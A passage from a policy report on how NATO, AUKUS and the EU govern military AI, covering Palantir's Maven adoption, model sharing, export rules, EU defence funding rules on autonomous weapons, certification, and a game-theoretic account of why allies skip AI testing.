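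Installing Maven took longer than buying it. By March 2026 it was running at SHAPE in Belgium and at a subordinate command in the Netherlands, and a third command, in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to get it that spring. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, told Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". NATO declared Maven ready for routine use across the alliance in June 2026, about 21 months after it began defining the requirement and just within the 24 months that the Rapid Adoption Action Plan allows.

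The published evidence of Maven's effect concerns speed. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) reports that 20 to 50 soldiers can do battlefield data analysis that once took hundreds or thousands, and The Times wrote that decisions take minutes instead of hours. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was obtained or measures Maven's accuracy. AIN also cites a New York Times report that the war in Ukraine had shown the Americans the technology's limits.

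Smaller staffs also have less time to check the software's output. If Maven proposed 10,000 objects a day to 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts, an analyst would have less than two and a half minutes to check each one.

NATO showed Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise in Poland but did not officially test it there, for what an official called technical reasons. NATO therefore expected its top headquarters to start using the software before testing it at the exercise that normally checks whether systems work together.

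### What members have bought

A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan in 2025 that nine NATO countries were already using Maven. NATO's purchase cannot be the reason those countries adopted it, and their experience may well have influenced NATO.

Poland is the clearest case of a member that bought Maven after NATO did. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported the contract on 30 November, and *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) described how widely the country will use it. According to Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*, the contract lasts five years, or about $60 million a year. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, defended the purchase by pointing out that Ukraine and NATO already used the technology. His argument is some evidence of NATO's influence, but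 Poland borders Ukraine and might have bought Maven because of the war alone.

Other members have chosen differently. The table draws on Fakti.bg, Euronews and a November 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*.

| Member | Choice of software |
|---|---|
| Poland | Maven for five years; is also developing two systems of its own, AIRON and NEFRYT |
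| Britain | Three-year agreement with Palantir, signed in 2025 |
| Denmark | Seven-year deal for Maven and another Palantir product, Foundry; now looking for local replacements |
| Netherlands | Uses some Palantir software; wants a European alternative by 2028 |
| Germany | Shortlist that excludes Palantir; aims to deploy a system from 2027 |
| France | Is developing its own platform, Arcadia, with several suppliers; plans a version for the field by mid-2027 |

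Two of the six are trying to leave Palantir, and two never adopted its software as their main system. European firms have begun to compete for these customers. On 11 November the German company Helsing unveiled Clarity, a platform in which hundreds of AI agents analyse images, signals and written reports at the same time while human operators approve every target, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir’s military AI*.

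### How a product becomes a standard

Suppose the country that bought the vehicle-finding tool does not use Maven, but the multinational headquarters it reports to does. The tool's flags are useful to that headquarters only if they appear on its Maven screens, so the country asks the manufacturer for a connection. A manufacturer that expects several customers to ask will build the connection into the product. Competitors will copy it, and after a few years most new tools will work with Maven. Its formats will then be a de facto standard, which spread without anyone agreeing to it because other tools had to connect to Maven.

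The incentive to build converters for Maven grows with its number of users. A converter for Maven serves NATO's headquarters and every member that has bought the system, while a converter for a system used by only one ally opens up one market. A firm that can afford only one converter would probably start with Maven. Makers of rival command systems face the same choice, and Palantir has less reason to adapt to any one of them.

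A de facto standard can spread faster than a STANAG and needs no enforcement, but members have little say over it. NATO members have to ratify a new edition of a STANAG before it can change significantly. Palantir could change an interface in an ordinary software update, and every manufacturer that relies on it would have to adapt. Members also can't enter a reservation to part of a product, as they can to a STANAG. NATO could protect them by writing a contract that requires Palantir to publish its interfaces and give notice of changes, but it does not appear to have said whether its contract does this.

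Maven has not reached this position yet. Palantir designed it to connect to older systems and other companies' applications, so members can keep their own software and still exchange data through it. In June the company said it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia, or any other national system", according to Webull. A firm whose formats everyone had to use would have less reason to make that offer. Webull also describes a plan for a "European collaborative combat standard", with shared interfaces for fighter jets and combat drones from different countries. European governments may therefore write a formal standard partly to avoid depending on somebody else's product.

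At a conference in November, Germany's army chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, raised the problem of allies choosing different systems, noting that "we always fight in alliances". If Germany, France and the Netherlands each choose a different system, they will need converters to connect with one another as well as with Maven.

### What the allies promised in Ankara

At their summit in Ankara on 8 July 2026, NATO's leaders addressed shared AI in one sentence: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) does not define "warfighting cloud", but the term presumably means shared computing and storage that the forces of several countries can use to access data and run software.

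The declaration uses "interoperable" to describe only the cloud, although ECFR interpreted it as a pledge to make drones, the cloud and AI models all interoperable. A member could therefore adopt a powerful model that no ally can connect to and still do what its leaders promised.

The declaration also does not state who will own the cloud, which standards it will follow, what it will cost or when it will be ready. It does not mention the six principles of responsible use. The leaders announced more than $50 billion in new purchases in the same document but did not break the figure down, so it is unclear whether any of that money pays for the cloud.

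In the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara*, LeAnne Noelani Howard expected allies to find it harder to agree on the cloud and the models than on other equipment, and urged them to aim for progress within months. The 32 governments have to decide whose software will hold their secrets, which they don't have to do when buying more artillery.

### One model for the whole alliance

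Major General Paul Lynch had been more specific two months before the summit, when he called for a common AI model and interface in front of an audience of mostly American intelligence suppliers in Colorado. Military Times quotes him as saying that NATO also needs new rules on data use, classification, contracts and the release of information, which he called "unglamorous work". He said NATO was good at governance, but it was still undecided whether it would apply the same rigour to AI before the technology outpaced its rules.

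A common model would save a great deal of testing. If all members used one vehicle-finding tool, they could share the same 3,000 trials for each version and each set of conditions. Analysts in two countries would also get the same answer from the same footage if they used the same version and settings.

The disadvantage of sharing AI tools is that allies would be worse at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose two allies use different tools that each miss 10% of vehicles, and the misses are independent. Both tools would miss a given vehicle 1% of the time. If the allies used the same tool on the same footage, both would miss it 10% of the time, and the second ally's check would add nothing. In practice, different tools fall somewhere in between, since developers often train them on similar images.

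CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, by Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan, also warns that a one-size-fits-all approach to collecting data, training models and choosing uses "will likely push models to failure", and that no master dataset exists for measuring an AI system's general performance. A model that does well on satellite images of ports may do badly on drone footage of farmland.

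NATO could adopt the common interface without the common model. Members would agree on how a tool receives images and reports its findings and confidence, and could then run several models side by side. They would still have to agree on what 80% confidence means, because findings reported at 80% may be right four times in five for one model and only half the time for another. Lynch's speech was one official's proposal, and NATO does not appear to have adopted a common model since. But the spread of Maven through its headquarters brings it closer to a common interface.

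### AUKUS and the exchange of models

AUKUS is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its members also work together on other technologies, including AI. In April 2023 the three countries held their first joint AI trial at Upavon in southern England. Their drones worked as a group to detect and track military vehicles, which makes the trial the closest real counterpart to the vehicle-finding tool. Britain's defence ministry reported that the three nations had exchanged AI models and retrained models while the drones were in flight. It called both world firsts.

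If an Australian drone can run a British model, the two countries do not have to buy the same drone or share all their footage. This avoids part of the data problem that Lin-Greenberg described, because a trained model carries much of what it learned from the images without containing the images. The partners still need a small coordination standard for model inputs and outputs. Retraining in flight is useful when the enemy changes its camouflage, but the drone then lands with a different model from the one tested before take-off.

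The British announcement did not say how many vehicles the models found, how many false alarms they raised, or how much the retraining helped. The trial therefore shows that the exchange is technically possible, but not whether an ally's model is as good as one's own.

The partners have since run trials under harder conditions. In late 2023 they exposed robotic vehicles in South Australia to electronic attack, including interference with satellite navigation, and in 2024 they used AI-equipped drones to locate ground targets in a more realistic military exercise. The governments said this would shorten the time needed to find targets. They do not appear to have published error rates for any of the trials.

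The project closest to everyday use involves submarine hunting. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they would run common AI algorithms on systems including the P-8A patrol aircraft, to process data from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. All three countries fly the P-8A, so they could fit the software to one type of aircraft, whereas NATO members would have to fit a shared model to many.

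AUKUS governments also had to change their export laws. American arms export rules cover software and technical data as well as weapons, so sending a trained targeting model to an ally can require a licence. Since September 2024 the United States has let approved companies and agencies in Australia and Britain receive many controlled items without one, although a list of excluded technologies remains. Both partners eased their own rules in return. Australia's government estimated that its changes would remove the need for about 900 permits, covering exports worth A$5 billion a year. That estimate measures paperwork saved, and there is no comparable public figure for how many more AI models the three countries have exchanged as a result.

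An exemption for two close partners does little for the rest of NATO. Canada has its own, but other European allies still need American permission for many of the same transfers. The exemption is an American regulation, so Washington can also narrow or withdraw it.

### The dispute over drone software

The US Air Force maintains the Government Reference Architecture, drone software that raises the question of who controls a shared system. Operators can use it to add new algorithms, sensors or weapons to drones they already own, whoever made them. The buyer of the vehicle-finding tool could, in principle, install it on several types of drone without rebuilding it for each one.

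Much of the code is hidden from European manufacturers, so a government that adopted the software as delivered could not check everything it does on its drones or adapt it freely. ECFR also asks what would happen in an operation that Washington opposed, citing the Storm Shadow missiles that Britain and France supplied to Ukraine. Ukraine initially could not use them against targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules, which let Washington decide where Ukraine could fire them.

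The United States has good reasons to keep control. It has more experience of connecting its forces digitally than any ally except Ukraine, and offering one tested architecture is quicker than waiting for 32 governments to write another. Somebody also has to decide which changes are safe, since a bad update could ground several countries' drones at once. ECFR partly concedes this case, since its preferred model is Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt but whose core a central authority maintains. Washington also has a reason to keep some of the code secret, because an adversary could search it for weaknesses in American drones.

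These reasons support having a custodian and limiting who sees the code. They are weaker grounds for excluding allied governments, which already handle American secrets under other agreements. Cleared allied engineers could inspect the code without making it public, and a multinational body could approve changes, as ECFR proposes. But that body might act more slowly than the US Air Force, and a single member might be able to delay an urgent update.

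### Access to the strongest models

The Ankara promise to adopt "powerful AI models" raises the same question about the models themselves. Shortly before the summit, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, described how Washington decides which allies can use the most advanced AI. The dispute mainly concerned Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. Washington then alternated between export controls and wider access for allies, and European institutions publicly demanded access.

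The case for American control is stronger for Mythos than for drone software. In a government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. It could do the same to any ally's systems, and each additional government with access gives spies another place to steal it from. Restricting access also gives defenders time to fix flaws before others learn to exploit them.

An ally without access cannot search its own networks with the best tool, and a badly defended ally also puts the United States at risk because the two exchange secrets. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies can have every capability available to adversaries if they move first, which they can hardly do while waiting for permission. Britain's early access suggests a workable compromise, in which allies evaluate a model under supervision before they use it widely. Even so, frequent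 policy changes make it risky for a member to build its defences around a model it might lose.

NATO would add to this dependence if it carried out its plan to bring new models into its headquarters through Maven. It could then need an American company's platform, another American company's model and the US government's permission for a single service.

### Speed against dependence

Maven's main advantage over its European rivals is that it is already in use. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had yet to find anything as good at combining diverse data. Loic Mougeolle, who runs the French start-up Comand AI, acknowledged that European military software is not yet world-class, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). A person familiar with the German shortlist told Reuters that the candidates would not match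 Palantir but could provide about 80% of what the forces need within a year.

How much the missing 20% matters depends on when a war might come. NATO officials have warned that Russia could be able to attack on a large scale as early as 2029. A member that waits until 2027 for a weaker system could still have it before then if the project runs on time, but German projects, such as Euro Hawk, sometimes do not.

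Contracts can reduce some of the risk. Thomas Daum, the head of Germany's cyber defence, called it "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give industry staff access to the national database. Poland addressed the same concern by having its own forces control the servers and encryption keys and giving Palantir no remote access. Palantir has assured Europeans that NATO's system has no "kill switch".

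These terms protect the data and prevent anyone from shutting the system down remotely, but they do not guarantee updates. If Washington barred the company from supporting a customer, the software would keep running but go out of date as drones, jammers and camouflage changed. European governments have some reason to worry about this, since the United States suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine in March 2025.

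A supplier can also neglect a customer without any political decision. In February 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the company "really doesn't have the bandwidth to do anything that's difficult outside of America", according to Fortune (2026). Karp was describing a period of soaring American demand, and Palantir has since signed the Polish contract, but a small ally that needed a change for its own forces could still have to wait behind the Pentagon.

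Buying European would not remove the problem entirely. German officials feared that Arcadia would replace an American dependency with a French one, according to internal notes seen by Politico (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*). Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister responsible for arms purchases, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of AI knowledge but that it is "very fragmented".

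NATO's headquarters can gain from Maven's speed while members run their own, different systems, as long as all the systems can exchange data through interfaces that no single supplier controls. National forces could then keep working if Maven failed, though members would have to pay for data converters between the systems and test them after every update. Poland is trying a similar approach nationally by buying Maven for five years while it develops AIRON and NEFRYT. It could build a replacement in that time, but its staff will also be learning Maven and connecting other equipment to it, which will make switching more expensive.

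## Planning, funding rules and certification in the European Union

Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members also belong to the European Union (EU). Unlike NATO, the EU can pass laws that bind its members and can attach conditions to large amounts of funding. It is also a kind of alliance, because Article 42(7) of the EU treaty obliges members to aid "by all the means in their power" any member that suffers armed aggression on its territory. Neutral members such as Austria and Ireland still keep their own defence policies.

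The EU treaties leave national security to member states, so when the EU legislates on weapons, it usually treats them as an industrial matter. For example, the *EDIP Regulation* (2025), which set up a funding programme for the defence industry, rests on treaty articles about the single market, industry, cooperation with countries outside the EU, and financial rules. Such laws need a qualified majority of governments and the approval of the European Parliament, so one government cannot block them, whereas it could block a NATO standard.

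### The 35% benchmark

In November 2007, defence ministers agreed on several spending benchmarks in the European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps EU members plan and buy together. One was that 35% of their equipment spending should go to joint purchases with other EU members. Joint buying matters for AI because two armies that buy the same vehicle-detection tool under one contract can also share the tests. But the benchmark doesn't mention AI or any other technology, and there is no penalty for missing it.

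Members have fallen far short of the benchmark. Defense News (2025) gave 18% as the latest available figure, from 2021. According to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), joint purchases with other EU members made up only 11% of equipment spending in 2025. The report also gives a figure of 24%, but that includes joint purchases with countries outside the EU, so it is not comparable with the benchmark. Members spent €115 billion on equipment that year and reported less than €13 billion of it as joint purchases with other members, when the benchmark called for about €40 billion.

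The true share is probably somewhat higher, because only 19 of the 27 members reported European joint purchases and the agency suspects that some reported too little. Individual members reported that joint purchases of all kinds made up between 0% and 55% of their equipment spending. Still, the European share would have to more than triple to reach 35%.

The European Defence Agency has blamed the war in Ukraine for part of the shortfall. Governments wanted to fill gaps quickly and bought finished products, often from outside Europe. Joint purchases also had a reputation for being complicated. These pressures may explain why the share fell, but members were already at about half the benchmark in 2021, before the full-scale invasion.

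Members may be buying more equipment together than before, even though the joint share has fallen, because they are also buying much more alone. They spent about €61 billion on equipment in 2023. At the earlier share of 18%, joint purchases would have been €11 billion, less than the joint purchases they reported for 2025.

### Promises under PESCO

In 2017 most EU members joined Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), which combines joint defence projects with binding commitments. Each participant regularly submits a national plan explaining how it will meet those commitments. The EU treaty lets the Council, where the governments meet, suspend a member that no longer meets them, a penalty that NATO's planning process lacks. The Council does not appear to have suspended any member.

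The agency's spending data show which kinds of promises members tend to keep. PESCO uses the first benchmark in this table, and the others are EU benchmarks for the same defence budgets.

| Benchmark | Goal | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defence spending that goes to equipment and research | 20% | 32%; 23 of 27 members reached 20% |
| Share of defence spending that goes to research and technology | 2% | 1.6% |
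| Share of equipment spending on joint European purchases | 35% | 11%, based on 19 members |
| Share of research and technology spending on joint European projects | 20% | Below the goal; only nine members reported |

Members met the investment benchmark, which each can reach alone by buying more equipment, but missed both benchmarks that require working with others. Investment grew by 75% in real terms between 2023 and 2025, and the war in Ukraine is a much more likely cause than PESCO. The data also cover only money, whereas PESCO's commitments include things that are harder to count, such as having forces ready to deploy.

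The European Defence Agency's (2024) review of national defence plans also found that members had favoured national strategies over joint efforts for decades. This resembles the pattern in NATO's capability targets, which the Netherlands met early when it wanted the equipment anyway.

### A weapon the EU will not pay to develop

The European Defence Fund gives grants to companies and research institutes from different member states that develop military technology together. Its 2025 call offered just over €1 billion, with €460 million for research and €605 million for developing capabilities. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which set up the fund, bars funding for the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack human targets. According to Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a report for the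 disarmament group Article 36, this was the first binding act at international level to explicitly address autonomy in weapons.

Governments had rejected a similar rule a few years earlier. While negotiating a €500 million predecessor to the fund, the European Parliament wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons by name, along with cluster munitions and anti-personnel landmines. EUobserver reported that the negotiators dropped the named exclusions at the Council's request and excluded only products that international law already prohibited. Because no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, that wording would have done little to keep them out.

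The rule in the current fund requires only the "possibility" of meaningful human control, so a munition might qualify if its operator can approve each strike, even if the operator can also switch the approval step off. The regulation does not appear to define "meaningful". It exempts early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures, and it does not cover weapons that attack only objects, such as other drones.

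Suppose several companies applied for a grant to develop the vehicle-finding tool. The rule would not stop them, because the tool only flags vehicles for an analyst. If they then connected it to a munition that dived at every flagged vehicle without human approval, whether the rule applied would depend on whether hitting a truck counts as a strike against its driver. A reviewer could reasonably decide that it does, since the driver would probably die, but a company could argue that the truck was the target.

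### How the Commission screens proposals

Applicants to the fund assess the ethical issues in their own projects. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then screens the proposals with the help of independent experts and examines serious cases more closely before signing a grant.

The ENAAT (2025) report, by a European network that campaigns against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It says that several members of the European Parliament and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, have repeatedly raised concerns that the ethics checks lack transparency. ENAAT opposes the fund's purpose, so it is unlikely to judge the checks generously. But the weakness it describes is real, because a company that wants a grant has little reason to describe its weapon as uncontrollable.

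There seems to be no public record of the Commission refusing a proposal under the autonomous weapons rule. ENAAT reports that the Commission excluded no companies in the 2021 call, but that figure concerns the EU's general rules on who may receive its funding. The absence of refusals could mean that the rule deters companies from proposing the weapons it bars, that no company wanted to build one with EU money, or that the screening missed a prohibited proposal.

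The European Defence Fund's rule on human control does not apply to national programmes. EU members spent €17 billion on defence research and development in 2025, about 16 times what the fund offered in that year's call. A company that lost a grant because its weapon left no room for human control could ask its own government to fund the work instead, and that government could buy the finished weapon. In November 2026 the EU published amendments to the fund's regulation. Crowell & Moring's *EU Simplifies Rules On Defense Procurement And Transfers Of Defense-Related Products* (2026) describes them as simplifying the fund's management and protecting companies' intellectual property. Neither change would extend the rule to national spending.

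### Why the AI Act leaves out military systems

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and places heavier duties on riskier uses. It does not apply to systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The lawmakers gave two main reasons for the exemption. The treaties leave national security to the member states and treat defence policy separately from the single market. The lawmakers also considered international law, including the laws of war, a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

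The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) points out that rules meant to make AI transparent and accountable can conflict with an army's need for secrecy and fast decisions. This conflict is a stronger argument against publishing test results than against running the tests, because an army could measure an AI tool's false alarms and keep the results secret.

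The AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military purposes. A company that sells the vehicle-finding tool only to armies is therefore exempt. If it also offers the tool to police forces looking for stolen cars, the Act applies, though the company's duties depend on how risky the police use is. If an army lends its copy to a civilian agency to find cars trapped by a flood, the Act applies to that use. An army that uses a civilian product only for military purposes does not have to comply.

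Armies may benefit indirectly from this arrangement. A company that has already documented its training data for civilian customers can give the same documents to a defence ministry at little extra cost. But it could also make a separate military version that does not undergo the civilian checks.

### The agency's work on trustworthy AI

Common defence standards could fill part of the gap left by the AI Act, and the EDA published its white paper on the subject in May 2025. Ten of the 16 authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, and three worked for the Italian and Romanian defence ministries. EU defence ministries approved the text, but the agency presents it as "food for thought". It contains no pass/fail criteria for systems, and members do not have to use it.

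The white paper lists more than 30 properties that a buyer could check. They include reliability, explainability, certification and controllability, which covers meaningful human control. The definition of governability repeats NATO's principle of that name almost word for word. The authors also propose a way to use the list when buying a system:

1. Before the critical design review, the buyer and the developer work out what could go wrong. For the vehicle-finding tool, one risk is that it flags a column of refugees as a military convoy.
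2. They link each risk to properties that they can measure. In this case, they might choose accuracy and robustness, with the rate of false alarms on footage of civilian columns as the metric.
3. The developer builds in a remedy, such as requiring an analyst to confirm every flag that shows people on foot.
4. Testers use the same metric to find out how well the remedy works, and the buyer decides whether to accept the risk that remains.

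This is more concrete than NATO's published principles because measurement comes before purchase, though the buyer still chooses how much risk to accept.

The paper also addresses the problem that test results expire when a system is updated. An army might retrain a model overnight for the next day's mission, leaving too little time to repeat a full certification. The paper recommends "incremental qualification", in which testers check each update in stages before it reaches live missions. It also expects armies to rely more on monitoring a system while it runs, with a backup ready to take over if it behaves strangely. A monitor could notice that the vehicle-finding tool was receiving footage of snow when its developers had trained it only on summer fields, but it would have more trouble noticing a confident mistake in familiar conditions.

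The white paper is less convincing on deception. It calls painting tanks pink to fool an AI system a "very remote concern" while machines still cannot perform basic tasks, such as driving across country without satellite navigation. Those priorities may suit a self-driving vehicle, but not the vehicle-finding tool, whose targets have strong reasons to hide and whose users would meet new camouflage in the first weeks of a war.

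The paper recommended that the agency draw up a management plan for AI standards in defence, in which experts would select the best existing standards and identify the missing ones. It noted that most civilian work on trustworthy AI still covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It also called for a list of suitable test centres, drawn from the agency's network of more than 300 military sites. The agency does not appear to have published an AI standards plan since then.

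### Certificates across borders

In much of the EU's single market, a product that one member has approved can be sold in the others. Weapons are largely an exception, because the treaties let members protect their essential security interests. As of early December 2026, no EU law appears to require a member to accept another's certificate for a military product without further checks.

The European Union's defence industry programme became law in December 2025 as *Regulation (EU) 2025/2643* (2025). Article 55 of the regulation is headed "Facilitation of the cross-certification process". According to the law firm Garrigues, the programme can fund the cross-certification of defence products and work that leads to mutual recognition. CMS, another law firm, notes that the programme ends in December 2027 unless lawmakers extend it.

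Five months after the regulation was adopted, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an association of technology companies, was still asking governments to recognise certificates and security approvals that another trusted EU or NATO body had already issued. Recognition would be voluntary and decided project by project, with "justified national safeguards" still in place. Automatic recognition would save companies money, so the modest request suggests that they did not expect governments to agree to more. The proposal resembles NATO's voluntary clause on recognising certification standards.

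A second law, Directive 2026/2383, covers moving military goods between member states and buying them. The Commission proposed it in June 2025, and it entered into force on 23 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Omnibus V Defense Procurement Reform* (2026). Member states have until 24 February 2028 to apply it. The certification in the directive applies to companies judged reliable enough to receive military goods under simpler licences, not to the goods themselves.

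The licences could matter for AI because sending software to another member state can require one. According to the National Law Review's *EU Defence Transfers and Procurement*, a supplier can use a general licence within one to three days, while a simple individual licence takes six to seven weeks. If a developer retrained an AI tool every six weeks, a partner waiting for an individual licence would receive each version about when the next one was ready. Members must now publish general licences for projects under EU defence industrial programmes and for lasting partnerships between companies in different member states. But national authorities keep their own licence conditions, and the final text omits powers the Commission wanted for harmonising them.

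The same directive reduces the number of purchases that EU procurement rules cover by raising the threshold for supply and service contracts from €432,000 to €2 million. A ministry that buys a trial version of the tool for €1 million will therefore follow only national rules.

The Commission planned to propose a single market for defence and a wider reform of procurement rules on 9 December 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Еврокомиссия хочет взять под контроль закупки вооружений странами ЕС, пишут СМИ* (2026). ПРАЙМ is a Russian state news agency and was relaying a Brussels newsletter, so the date is less certain than the plan itself, which Crowell & Moring also expected. Mutual recognition would fit such a proposal, but the Commission had not published its contents by mid-November, and some governments firmly oppose further EU integration of the defence industry. Any proposal would also need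 the approval of the Parliament and the Council, and the 2026 directive took 17 months from proposal to entry into force.

### Which instrument changed behaviour

The benchmark's effect is easier to judge because the agency publishes the share that members report. Eighteen years after ministers set the goal, that share was less than a third of the target. The benchmark may have kept the share from falling further, but nobody has compared EU members with similar states that never agreed to one.

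The autonomous weapons rule has no comparable number. The Commission could help show whether the rule changed anything by publishing how many proposals it refused and how many applicants redesigned a weapon after the ethics screening. Researchers could also check whether the same companies develop weapons for their own governments that the fund would not support. The rule sets out what the EU will not fund, but without such evidence, its effect on the weapons that companies build is unknown.

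Another funding condition offers better evidence that money can influence governments. In 2025 the EU created Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which lends members up to €150 billion for defence purchases. With some exceptions, at least two states have to take part in each purchase. The European Defence Agency (EDA) reported that the condition was having "initial effects", as governments began to open existing contracts to one another through an online platform. The agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counted more than 400 projects on the platform within five months, from 26 members and seven partner countries.

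A listed project is not yet a joint purchase, and the agency cautioned that its data did not show the full impact. According to Defence24's *Europe's defence readiness. Is 2030 impossible to achieve?*, about €20 billion of the loans remained unused in October 2026. Even so, governments that had missed a voluntary benchmark for 18 years started offering to share contracts within months of being offered cheap loans to do so.

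SAFE rewards governments for cooperating on equipment they already want, which makes it easier to accept than a rule that requires them to give something up. The EU could also use such loans to encourage restraint, by lending for AI tools only after they had passed a common test on civilian traffic. Members would first have to agree on the test, and a government that disliked it could still buy the tool from its own budget. The condition would therefore have most influence on members that find it expensive to borrow on their own.

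## What the eight cases share and where they differ

Across the eight cases, members usually did more when they stood to lose something by ignoring an instrument, as EU governments did once cheap loans depended on buying together. The last column of the table gives the furthest step for which there is evidence: (1) agreement, (2) national adoption, (3) changed forces or purchases, and (4) changes that would not have happened otherwise.

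| Case | Who decides | Who pays | What ignoring it costs a member | How long it takes | Who checks | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's AI strategies | All members, by consensus | Each member | Nothing, except perhaps criticism | No deadline; NATO revised the first after less than three years | Each member itself | 1, with a few signs of 2 |
| Capability targets | The allies; a member cannot veto its own targets | The member | Criticism in NATO's reviews | Four-year cycle; up to 19 years to meet all targets | NATO staff, every two years | 3, mostly for equipment the member wanted |
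| STANAGs | All members; each then chooses its answer | Each member | Nothing directly, but its equipment may not work with allies' | About two years to write, by one estimate | Members report on themselves; test centres check rifle ammunition | 2; 3 for rifle ammunition |
| Mission networks | Participating countries write the rules | Each country that connects | It cannot connect | About two years for most of the Afghan coalition to join | Joint tests | 4, from Afghanistan |
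| Drone airworthiness | National authorities, often using NATO's standard | Buyer and manufacturer | No routine flights over inhabited areas | 11 years for Protector, including development | National certifiers | 4, from Euro Hawk and Protector |
| NATO's certificate for responsible AI | NATO's review board and the allies | Not public | Nothing; members may choose not to use it | Due in 2023, still unpublished in December 2026 | Nobody yet | None |
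| Maven and AUKUS | NATO for its headquarters; governments for their forces | Whoever buys | It needs converters to share data | 21 months from requirement to routine use of Maven | NATO accredits Maven's security; no published accuracy tests | 3 for Maven; AUKUS mostly at trials |
| EU planning and funding | Ministers for benchmarks; governments and Parliament for most laws | Members, with EU grants and loans | Nothing for the benchmark; the grant or loan for funding rules | 18 years without meeting the benchmark; months for the loans | The European Defence Agency collects data; the Commission screens grants | 1 for the benchmark; early signs of 3 for the loans |

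The loss a state faces for ignoring an instrument matches the last column better than anything else in the table. The evidence for step 4 comes from mission networks and drone certification, where a state that ignores the rules immediately loses something it wants. Independent checking has much less effect by itself. NATO's regular reviews did not get the Netherlands to create its missing infantry battalions. Speed doesn't explain much either, because a drone certificate takes years to earn and is still effective.

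### Why members keep a video format and skip a test

One explanation for this pattern comes from *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982), which distinguishes two problems that lead states to make agreements. In a coordination problem, states want to avoid the same bad outcome, such as aircraft following different traffic rules, and only have to settle on one solution. In a collaboration problem, each state does better by breaking the agreement, although all would be better off if everyone kept it. Stein argued that states keep coordination agreements without enforcement, while collaboration agreements need someone to watch for cheating and make sure that states comply.

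*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) draws a similar distinction between coordination standards and restraint standards. Restraint standards resemble rules against pollution because each party is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

Suppose two alliance members are each choosing a format for drone video, and each gains 2 if the formats match and 0 if they do not. Once the formats match, a member that switches alone immediately drops from 2 to 0, without anyone having to punish it. Stein calls an agreement self-enforcing only when the loss from breaking it is immediate and follows from the member's own decision.

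Now suppose the same two members agree to test their vehicle-finding tools for false alarms. Testing costs a member 1 and gives each of the two 0.6, because fewer false flags reach either army's gunners. These are the results for one member:

| | The other member tests | The other member skips |
|---|---|---|
| This member tests | 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |
| This member skips | 0.6 | 0 |

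Each member is 0.4 better off skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip and end up with 0, although each would have gained 0.2 if both had tested.

An alliance can change this result by adding more than 0.4 to the value of testing. If only certified members may join a mission network, and joining is worth 0.5, a member is 0.1 better off if it tests than if it skips the tests. A subsidy of 0.5 for testing or a fine of 0.5 for skipping it would have the same effect. NATO cannot fine its members, but it controls access to its networks, and the EU can lend money on conditions.

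### When the promise of access is too weak

The value of 0.5 depends on who else has joined. If each connected member makes the network worth 0.05 more to a newcomer, eight members make it worth exactly 0.4, and testing is worthwhile only once a ninth has joined. An alliance that required certificates for an empty network might never reach nine members. The Afghan network avoided this problem because connecting to the United States alone was very valuable from the start.

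A condition of access also works only if members believe that the alliance would shut them out. When an ally is excluded, the others lose whatever they would gain from having it on the network, so a large ally can expect them to give way in a crisis. The condition is therefore likely to work best on small members and in peacetime, although the largest armies field most of the AI.

Allies could also enforce testing themselves by threatening to stop if others do. Suppose two allies each gain 0.2 in every year that both test. An ally that skips testing gains 0.6 that year, but nothing afterwards if the other stops testing for good. Testing is the better choice if the ally values next year's gains at more than two-thirds of this year's.

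Stein doubted that states could rely on this, because they cannot be sure their relationship will last and the stakes are high enough for them to fear exploitation. NATO's members have been allies since 1949, so they may be an exception. But the threat works only if each ally can see whether the others tested, and test results are often secret. In an alliance of 32, a member that stopped testing to punish one ally would also hurt the other 30.

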